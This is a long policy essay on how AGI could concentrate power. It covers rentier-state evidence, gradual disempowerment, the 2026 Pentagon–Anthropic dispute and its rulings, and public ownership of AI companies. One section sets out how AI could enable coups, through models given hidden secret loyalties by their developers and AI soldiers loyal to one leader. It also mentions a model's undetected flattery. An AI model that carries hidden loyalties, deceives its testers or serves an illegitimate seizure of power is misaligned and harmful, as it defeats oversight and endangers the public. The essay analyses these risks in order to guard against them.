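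Companies depend on their staff's consent as well as their labour. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by hiding a product fault that 200 employees know about. Each employee has a 1% chance of refusing to go along and telling a regulator, which would cost the company $100 million. The chance that at least one speaks out is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The company's expected loss is therefore about $87 million, so it does better by fixing the fault.

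If AI systems did most of the work and only five people knew about the fault, the chance of exposure would fall to about 5% and the expected loss to $5 million. Hiding the fault would then be more profitable than disclosing it. In this example, honesty is more profitable only if at least 69 people know.

Real employees influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent, and staff who own shares may all keep quiet. Employees don't always push for caution, either. OpenAI's staff, for example, helped bring back Sam Altman. A government laboratory that replaced its staff would also lose potential whistleblowers.

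### Who would end up with the power

Drago and Laine expect that the power most people lose will go to other people, at least for a while. AI companies, governments, landlords and energy firms would grow richer by trading with one another, and everyone else would live on their charity. In that case owners would gain as the public loses, so it matters a great deal who the owners are and who can overrule them.

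Kulveit and colleagues think the owners could lose control too, without any person or AI planning a takeover. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its competitors, so its managers would hand more decisions to AI. Officials would do the same to keep up with other states. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, replacing a corporate owner with a government one would help only if the government could better resist the pressure to hand over decisions.

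They distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little influence over the economy or the state, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to get necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Relative disempowerment could pass the tests of shared benefits and protection from harm while failing the test of having a say. People with rising incomes might not notice their lack of influence until they wanted something changed.

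The two accounts also differ on redistribution. Drago and Laine think a strong democracy could share out the wealth from AI, though they doubt that many countries could manage it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income would move the problem to the state. If people lived on government payments and had no labour or taxes to withhold, leverage would shift from them to the government.

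Drago and Laine want developers to build technologies that keep people economically useful and prevent anyone from monopolising AGI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that could argue for people's interests at the speed of other AI systems. But they acknowledge that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

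### What happened in oil-rich states

Some countries, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their income from sources other than their people's work. The usual example is an oil exporter whose ruler can keep taxes low, buy support and ignore everyone else. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013) reviews the research and finds robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some types of corruption.

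By contrast, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on natural resources. They argued that earlier studies could mistake lasting differences between countries for an effect of oil, so they followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Many versions of their analysis suggested that resources had helped democracy.

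*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that the effect of oil had changed. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant production became democratic at more than twice the rate of producers, and at five times the rate when the comparison used a higher threshold for oil income. Andersen and Ross attribute the change to the 1970s, when governments across the developing world took over the oil industry from a handful of foreign companies that had kept most of the profits.

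If this is right, oil money protected rulers only once it went to the government. This is a warning about a state that owns AGI or gets most of its revenue from taxing it. It supports private ownership less strongly, because most of the oil companies were foreign, whereas American AI companies can spend their profits on American politics and did so in 2026.

Researchers still disagree about how widely the resource curse applies. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner) argues that it is largely confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that oil may have helped some new democracies elsewhere to survive. Bergougui and Murshed (2020) studied 100 developing countries and found apparent evidence of a curse when they did not account for pre-existing democratic institutions. *Ballots over Barrels* (Swenson and Schmoll) finds that Guyana's huge oil discovery has not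 transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts. *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse* (Schmoll and Swenson) reports no consensus that the curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

The evidence fits fairly well with the narrower claim that income which doesn't depend on people strengthens whoever is already in charge. It gives more reason to worry about AGI in an autocracy than in a country where voters can already remove their leaders.

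Autocrats with similar oil incomes have treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine quote political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute generous welfare in Oman and most of the Gulf monarchies to rulers' fear of revolt. AI could weaken that incentive by making dissent easier to detect and by replacing soldiers who might have changed sides.

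### Why Norway did better

Norway is the best-known success. Its oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per person, and Drago and Laine credit the country's institutions. *Mineral Rents and Social Development in Norway* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2011) explains how these institutions developed before oil production began in 1973. A stable democracy, an efficient civil service and a strong labour movement made it hard for narrow groups to seize the money. Most voters also gained more from public services than from tax cuts, which would have favoured the rich.

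But Norwegians kept working. The share of adults in the labour force rose from about 65% in 1970 to 80% in 2006, mainly because many more women took jobs. The government made this possible by spending on childcare and education, and it gained taxpayers in return. Norway shows that a democracy can share out a windfall while it still needs its people's work, but doing so is harder when that work is worth little. Even Norway's success may be incomplete. *Avoiding the resource curse?*, a history of Norwegian resource policy, concludes that it is hard to tell because the country still relies on oil and gas.

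The curse of AGI could be stronger than the curse of oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop the rest of the economy, and an oil state still needs soldiers and clerks. But people with cheap access to a capable AI model could use it to start a business or challenge an official decision, whereas they can't do much with crude oil. The strength of the curse will depend partly on whether ordinary people can get that access.

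### How a small group could seize power

The intelligence curse could develop without anyone wanting it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, consider what could happen if a few leaders did want to take power illegally. Such leaders have always needed help from soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991 failed partly because troops would not attack the Russian parliament. Davidson and colleagues argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, and they identify three risk factors:

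- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally and would not refuse an illegal order.
- The people who run an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty, which might go unnoticed when other institutions adopted them.
- A small group could keep the most powerful systems to itself and gain an advantage in planning, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons that nobody else could match.

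A head of government already commands the army, so the greatest danger in that case is probably AI soldiers who are loyal to the leader personally. A chief executive has no army but controls how the company trains its models, so building secret loyalty into them is a more likely route to power. A single national project could create all three risks at once, because the same few people would control the training, the best systems and their military use.

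Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards for both AI developers and governments. Developers should have rules against using their systems to seize power, apply those rules to their own executives, let auditors check the systems for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several institutions. Governments should set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy systems for critical work from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal system could not control the whole army or civil service.

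An AI system could also refuse improper orders, as a conscientious employee might. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its model to have. A passage quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the *California Law Review*, compares Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The passage instructs Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. If the training works, it would restore some of the protection that is lost when a company replaces its staff with AI. But Anthropic wrote the rule and could change it, or train another model without it, so outsiders would still need a way to check whether its models are trained to follow it.

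Some safeguards also give a few people more power. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to a model with powerful hacking abilities so they could repair their software. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this a useful precedent because it strengthens likely targets, but also points out that a few people in a private company decided who got the model.

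The strongest objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a seizure of power, including most of the rich and most people at rival AI companies, so they would have good reason to stop it. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the paper, agreed in a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, but said AI could change things faster than institutions can respond. She also warned that gradual changes could concentrate power without a coup. The two risks are connected, because a leader who no longer needs the public's work has less to lose by ignoring its protests.

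### Votes, property and customers

Governments in rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, most of whom no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. AGI would not take away anyone's right to vote. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but matter less, as politicians rely on AI to write laws that voters can't follow and the state has less to lose by reducing civil liberties.

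Pensioners are only a partial guide to what happens when people's work is no longer needed, because they live among workers who expect to retire and whom the state still needs. They still show that a group can do well for decades without producing much, provided it can punish politicians who neglect it at elections. So premise one is too strong if it treats economic usefulness as the only reason governments serve people. But votes protect people only while election winners control the AI systems that carry out their decisions.

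Property would survive automation too. Someone who owned shares in AI companies, or land those companies needed, could grow richer without working, and schemes to spread ownership might extend that income to everyone. But many people own almost nothing. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its wealth. And property keeps its value only if the state is willing to enforce owners' rights.

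Another objection is that companies need customers, so they won't let everyone become poor. Companies do need customers as a group, but that gives each one little reason to keep its staff. A company that replaced staff earning $100 million would lose only the part of that money they had spent on its products, perhaps $1 million. Owners also wouldn't profit from funding their customers' purchases. If a company paid $100 in tax so that people could buy $100 worth of its products, it would in effect be giving the products away.

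Owners could also sell to one another. Drago and Laine describe an economy in which AI companies, energy firms and governments trade among themselves to build data centres, weapons or a colony on Mars. American consumers now account for about 70% of spending, so this shift would take time, and companies that sell to households would lobby against it. Those companies might be useful allies for the public during the transition, but they would lose influence as their sales fell.

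The process may be slow enough for the law to keep up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that technological progress continues without interruption. A war, a shortage of chips or a political backlash could interrupt it and give legislatures longer to act, though the delay would help only if they used it. Drago and Laine write that a country which taxed AI heavily to support its people might fall behind one that didn't, so each government could wait for the others to act first.

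Technology has both concentrated and spread power in the past. In an example Drago and Laine take from a study of competition between states, scarce bronze weapons let a small elite of charioteers dominate the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm far more ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. AGI would concentrate power as bronze did if only a few organisations could afford to run it, but might spread power more as iron did if good models became cheap and widely available.

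### Jobs in late 2026

American job figures are an early check on whether AI is replacing people's work. In November 2026 the number of jobs fell by 6,000, although analysts had expected a rise of about 90,000. The unemployment rate still fell to 4.0% because about 178,000 people left the labour force (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). Hourly wages rose 3% over the year, less than inflation at 3.7%. The government also cut its earlier figures for September and October by 78,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

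These numbers alone are weak evidence about AI. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) cites high interest rates and inflation as reasons for employers' caution. It also quotes an economist who thought the economy was at or near full employment, with few people left to hire. Investment in AI also helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs.

Evidence on particular groups is more informative. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. The two organizations found that the shortfall came mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and they name AI as a possible cause. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

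New graduates seem to be doing worst. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among those whose degrees were most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Drago and Laine had predicted that companies would freeze entry-level hiring first and lay off more senior staff later. The data so far fit the first part of that prediction, but employers often stop hiring beginners in an ordinary slowdown too.

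*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025. It found that after 2023, real wage growth was 6.7% lower in the occupations that used AI most, with no detectable effect on employment. The lowest-paid workers lost the most, while the effect on top earners was not significant. Workers can therefore keep their jobs but lose bargaining power, which the unemployment rate does not measure.

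Optimists can point to *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey forecast suggesting that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, although about 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn't keeping up* (2026) warns that standard statistics can miss jobs in new fields, so job losses may be easier to count than gains.

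None of these studies can test the effects of AGI. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer can still become a nurse, but that would help less if AI and robots could do both jobs. Job figures also can't show whether governments are losing interest in their citizens, so Drago and Laine suggest tracking where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached a similar share, a government could balance its budget while millions of its citizens earned nothing.

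## When the government directs privately owned AI companies

A government that depended on taxes from AI companies would want a say in how they were run, and it could get one without buying them. Officials can attach conditions to contracts, refuse licences, restrict exports, or pressure a company by threatening to do so. The United States moved partway towards this kind of soft nationalization in 2026, most visibly in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who sets the limits on military AI.

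### What officials can do short of a takeover

Most of the available measures have a light version and a heavy one.

| What officials want to influence | Light measure | Heavy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Regular reports on new models | A government veto over major decisions |
| Training | Notice before a large training run | A ban on training above a set amount of computing power |
| Customers | Identity checks on buyers | A ban on foreign users |
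| Staff and research | Background checks | Secret research and limits on changing jobs |
| Security | Minimum standards for protecting a model's weights | Moving the work to a guarded government site |
| Money | A special tax on profits | A large public shareholding |

A government would probably begin with light measures, because they are cheap and companies seldom fight them, and add heavier ones as it grew more worried. If foreign rivals started hiring away American researchers, officials might subsidise salaries and restrict what departing staff could take with them. If a rival army showed that it could fly swarms of armed drones without pilots, officials might steer the companies' research into defence contracts. If a small firm found a technique that let any competent laboratory design a deadly virus, officials might take over the firm and ban the technique everywhere else.

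Events don't have to follow that order. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models went straight to a heavy restriction on customers.

Full nationalization is harder. The Constitution requires the government to pay owners fairly for what it takes, and Google's parent company alone is worth trillions of dollars. Google also uses its AI models throughout its search, advertising and cloud businesses, so officials couldn't easily separate the part they wanted. Researchers could resign, and a president would need legal authority. In 1952, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he lacked that authority.

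These obstacles would not stop a government that was frightened enough. Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under a wartime law, and the government ran them until March 1920. If Congress came to believe that superintelligence was close and would decide the country's survival, it could fund and authorise a takeover. But that belief would probably take years to spread, and officials would use lighter measures in the meantime. By the time a takeover was politically possible, they might already control military uses, exports and security, which is most of what a defence ministry wants. Ownership would add the profits and more power over civilian products.

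### When two vetoes protect the public

Under soft nationalization, a company and a state share control, and their different incentives might lead them to restrain each other or to join forces. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has pointed to the hopeful possibility that they restrain each other, since either can stop a project that needs both to agree.

If the company and the government can each veto a use of AI, how well this protects the public depends on how far their interests overlap. Suppose 100 possible uses would harm the public, and the company would profit from 40 of them and the government would gain from 30. If the two lists are unrelated, only about 12 uses will be on both and go ahead. But if the company can make money from everything the government wants, its veto will stop none of the government's 30. Two vetoes also block good projects. If each side would approve 80 of 100 useful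 ones, again for unrelated reasons, only about 64 would go ahead.

Mass surveillance is an obvious case in which the government's and the company's interests overlap. The government learns about its critics and the company earns a fee, while the people under surveillance are harmed. The Chinese facial-recognition firms that Beraja and colleagues studied benefited from such sales. A government that fears China and a company that fears its competitors may also both gain from cutting a test short, while other people would suffer most of the harm from any accident.

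A state can also make a company's interests overlap with its own by making refusal expensive. A company may well refuse if it would lose only one contract, but if it would lose most of its customers, it may decide that complying is in its own interest.

### Anthropic's two refusals

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the relationship broke down. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used special versions called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, meaning the use of weapons that can kill without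 a person making the decision.

The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a danger at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It argued that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what a government could do with people's data, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to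 another supplier.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Hegseth was treating Anthropic as too dangerous to deal with while also treating its product as essential.

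Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then barred companies doing business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even for work unrelated to defence. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

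The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had been negotiating with Amodei, emailed him that they were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier Michael had written the memo in which he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about what the label meant for them. The company estimated that the full set of bans would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That is at least ten times what Anthropic would have lost if the Pentagon had simply bought from someone else, since their agreement was worth at most $200 million.

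### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's posts and deadlines made its argument look weaker than it is. In a democracy, voters choose the people who direct the armed forces, and those people answer to Congress and the courts, while Anthropic's executives are unelected. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it can't expect to become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government.

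If surveillance law is out of date, as Anthropic claims, Congress can change it, and the change will bind every supplier. A company's terms of service bind only its own customers, and the next chief executive can rewrite them. People who like Anthropic's two limits might also object to those another company sets. For example, a supplier with business in China could, just as sincerely, refuse to let its model help defend Taiwan.

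There is also a practical concern, because soldiers need to know that their equipment will work. Michael said that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told officials that the officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception to one of its limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation.

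Anthropic can't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so the Pentagon was wrong when it first warned that the company might switch Claude off in the middle of a battle. The government later argued that the Pentagon will need new versions, which Anthropic trains, and that testers might not notice if the company had trained its own moral views into one. Neomi Rao, one of the judges who heard the case in Washington, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government's worry is reasonable, because OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in GPT-4o, which nobody had tried to hide. Relying on one supplier for every new version also puts the Pentagon in the position that Hart and colleagues warned about with foreign policy.

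All of this gives the Pentagon a good reason to buy from someone else or build its own model, but much less reason to stop a company that makes aircraft parts from using Claude for its payroll. The case for leaving decisions to accountable officials is also weaker for surveillance than for battlefield tactics, because the people being watched are the voters who are supposed to hold those officials to account, and they may never learn that they are being watched.

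### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws. Congress gave the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, sole power to review decisions under one of those laws, so the company had to sue in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
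| Law behind the label | A military procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Legal meaning of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Failure to give notice first | Violated the Constitution | Lawful, because the matter was urgent |
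| Winner | Anthropic, on most claims | The Pentagon, by 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found the government's evidence thin. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. Its remaining argument was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, mainly because the company had argued with it in the press. Lin ruled that this was illegal retaliation for free speech. Her ruling blocked the ban on federal agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, expected the government to appeal.

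The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon in April, when it refused to suspend the label while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict.

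In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Rao accepted that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions", but held that the definition in the 2018 law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". They agreed that the Pentagon could not keep using an old version of Claude forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

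Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She pointed out that the law lists manipulation alongside acts such as sabotage, and concluded that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its limits openly in a contract. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, since the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But the judges disagree about why the government acted, and the record partly supports both sides. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and faced no consequences until it refused the new term, which supports Katsas and Rao. In Lin's favor, it had also kept its two limits for years, and nobody called it a security risk until the argument became public.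 Her explanation better fits the scale of the punishment, because a buyer concerned only about a contract term would have no reason to forbid other companies from doing business with the supplier.

The D.C. ruling left the 2018 label in force. On 13 October Anthropic asked the court's full bench to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company had received less protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations get (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably take it up, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

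### What the rivals did

Hegseth had told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced a deal to provide AI to the Pentagon. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. Amodei had lost a customer to OpenAI that day, so his account alone doesn't establish how much protection the deal offered. Under Hegseth's January order, any new contract with an AI developer, including OpenAI, was supposed to allow any lawful use.

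Competition makes a refusal less effective. Suppose four companies can build a good enough surveillance system, and each has a 70% chance of refusing on principle. If they decide independently, the chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%, compared with 70% for a single supplier. Having several developers keeps any one company from having too much power over the public, but it also gives a government more chances to find a company willing to build the system.

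A group of OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief, in a personal capacity, in support of Anthropic, even though it competes with their employers. They presumably did so because they could imagine their own employer in the same position.

The government still needed Anthropic. In April 2026, a month after the government called the company a threat, officials were discussing how to use its new Mythos model to defend computer systems, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. A company with something the state badly wants can therefore survive a refusal that would ruin an ordinary contractor, but only as long as it stays ahead of its competitors.

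### Public shares in AI companies

Contracts and labels let a government influence AI companies without sharing in their profits. Owning shares would also give it part of the profits. In June 2026, Trump showed interest in having the government take stakes in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50% public stake, but his plan has not become law. In July, news reports attributed the idea of a 5% public stake to OpenAI, but they described no signed agreement.

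Two recent US deals in other industries offer precedents. In June 2025 the government let Nippon Steel buy US Steel in return for a "golden share", which allows the president to block decisions such as moving jobs abroad but leaves the profits to Nippon Steel. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. That stake gave it a claim on profits but little control, because it got no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters.

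Dividends give the government a conflict of interest because it also writes the safety rules. Suppose a rule would cost an AI company $1 billion in profit. At a tax rate of 21%, the treasury would lose $210 million, plus its share of the remaining $790 million if it owns stock and the company pays out all its profits. Suppose the treasury also pays for 30% of any harm the company causes, through hospitals and disaster relief, while the victims bear the rest. A government that considered only its budget would adopt the rule if the treasury's savings from reduced harm exceeded its lost revenue.

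| Public stake | Revenue lost | Rule that prevents $1.5 billion of harm (treasury saves $450 million) | Rule that prevents $800 million of harm (treasury saves $240 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $210 million | Adopts it | Adopts it |
| 5% | $250 million | Adopts it | Rejects it |
| 50% | $605 million | Rejects it | Rejects it |

If nobody else gains or loses, the rule that prevents $1.5 billion of harm is worth its cost and the one that prevents $800 million is not. A government with half of the shares rejects both, and it would reject the worthwhile rule with any stake above about 30%. A government with no shares adopts the less effective rule, even though the rule costs more than it saves, because the government gives little weight to the company's loss. In this example, a government with the 5% stake makes the right decision on both rules.

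A small stake is therefore less worrying than a large one, and a state that taxes profits already has some of the same conflict. Real officials also care about more than the budget. Still, a finance minister counting on AI dividends to pay for pensions would be a powerful opponent of any pause.

It is hard to tell from past cases how much this matters. The US government owned part of General Motors from 2009 to 2013. In early 2014, weeks after the government sold its last shares, the company began recalling cars for an ignition switch fault that its compensation fund later linked to 124 deaths. The timing looks bad, but the federal safety regulator had decided against a formal investigation in 2007, before the government owned any of the company, as well as in 2010.

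Owning shares in one developer would also bias the government against the others. If it had owned part of OpenAI in February 2026, it could have profited from driving Anthropic's customers away.

Non-voting shares would keep a public stake from becoming a takeover, because officials could not use them to appoint directors or tell the company what to train. But they would pay the same dividends, and every decision in the table would be the same.

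An independent fund would do more to get safety rules adopted, provided it paid dividends directly to citizens, out of the treasury's reach. The rule that prevents $1.5 billion of harm would then cost the treasury only $210 million in tax, however many shares the fund held, and the treasury would adopt it. If the fund held a 50% stake, citizens would lose $395 million in dividends, or about $1.50 per American adult, which is too little for most people to lobby over. But if AGI took over most work and people came to live on their dividends, voters might resist a safety rule that cut their income.

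Norway's oil fund avoids the conflict by investing only abroad, in companies that Norway mostly doesn't regulate. An American fund for AI couldn't do that, since most of the leading developers are American. Its designers would also have to decide who appoints its managers. If the president could replace them at will and the shares carried votes, the fund wouldn't be independent in practice. A national fund would pay nothing to foreigners, unlike private shareholding open to investors worldwide.

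### Whether the state should take over

Supporters of nationalization start from the Pentagon's claim that decisions affecting everyone should belong to people voters can remove. They would apply it to AGI as a whole, since a system that could do most jobs and design weapons would affect far more people than any one military contract. A public owner could share out the income, end the race between domestic companies, and direct research to diseases whose victims can't pay for a cure. Taxpayers also funded much of the early research behind today's AI, and they would pay to clean up after a catastrophe. It seems unfair for them to carry that risk while shareholders keep most of the gains.

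The best reply comes from the Anthropic dispute. If the government had owned Claude in February 2026, Hegseth would have been negotiating with another official who worked for the same president. That official could have objected in private or resigned. Anthropic could publish its reasons, live on revenue from its other customers, and, unlike a state laboratory, sue the government. Americans learned about the disagreement over surveillance because Anthropic did these things.

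Supporters could propose putting the laboratory under an independent board whose members the president couldn't easily dismiss. That would help if courts were willing to protect the board, but in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of several such bodies while their lawsuits continued.

Opponents of government control think the state should do much less. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has long argued that people should, by default, be free to try new technologies without asking for permission. Opponents argue that many companies trying different things will find uses no planner would have thought of, and customers will abandon the bad ones. Officials know less about the technology than the people building it, and they tend to blame themselves more for an accident they allowed than for a cure they delayed. Established companies can also lobby for rules that keep newcomers out.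 Opponents also warn that any power a trusted administration acquires will later pass to one its supporters fear.

This argument is strong for ordinary products, where mistakes are small enough to learn from. It works badly for an accident that could kill millions of people, because nobody gets to try again and customers don't punish a company for risks that fall on strangers. People who make the argument also tend to assume that the government would stay out if there were no formal regulation. In 2026 the United States had no licensing system for AI, yet officials used a letter to cut off a company's foreign users and a social media post to try to cut off its business partners. Companies would have been safer under a law that set out what officials may do, required them to give reasons before acting, and let a judge stop them.

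Even then, much would depend on the judges. The law Lin applied already required Hegseth to find in writing that no milder measure would work and to explain the risk to Congress. She found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Pentagon had considered. Acting under the 2018 law, the Pentagon skipped the advance notice that Anthropic would normally have received. The D.C. Circuit ruled that any error was harmless because the company had been able to object afterwards.

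## Charters, shareholding and joint projects meant to serve a wider public

Companies and governments can restrain each other, but most of the people AGI will affect own no shares in the company that builds it and can't vote in the country where it operates. Several designs are meant to give the builders a reason to serve these people. Some change a company's charter or spread its profits and shares more widely, while others set up a joint or public project. Each depends on somebody having the power to overrule whoever controls the AGI and a reason to use that power.

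### What a public benefit charter changes

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter requires its directors to weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, gives its purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

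The charter mainly protects directors. If they delay a profitable model for safety reasons, shareholders will struggle to win a lawsuit against them. But directors who release the model anyway are almost as well protected, because Delaware courts accept nearly any balance that informed, disinterested directors choose. Only shareholders, not the people the company promises to benefit, can enforce that promise, and in a listed company they need to hold, alone or together, 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At about $99 a share, the price Anthropic reached on 30 November, the $2 million threshold is roughly 20,000 shares. A town that lost its water supply to a rogue AI agent could sue for damages, but it couldn't ask a court to make the directors put humanity first.

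Even the protection for directors may matter less than it seems, since American courts already give the directors of ordinary companies a lot of freedom. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded from the filing that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, and that its business plan depended on using AI to improve AI. The charter allowed that plan, and it also allowed the company to delay its next training run by six weeks a month later.

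### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later raised money through a company that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that company into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The Foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release.

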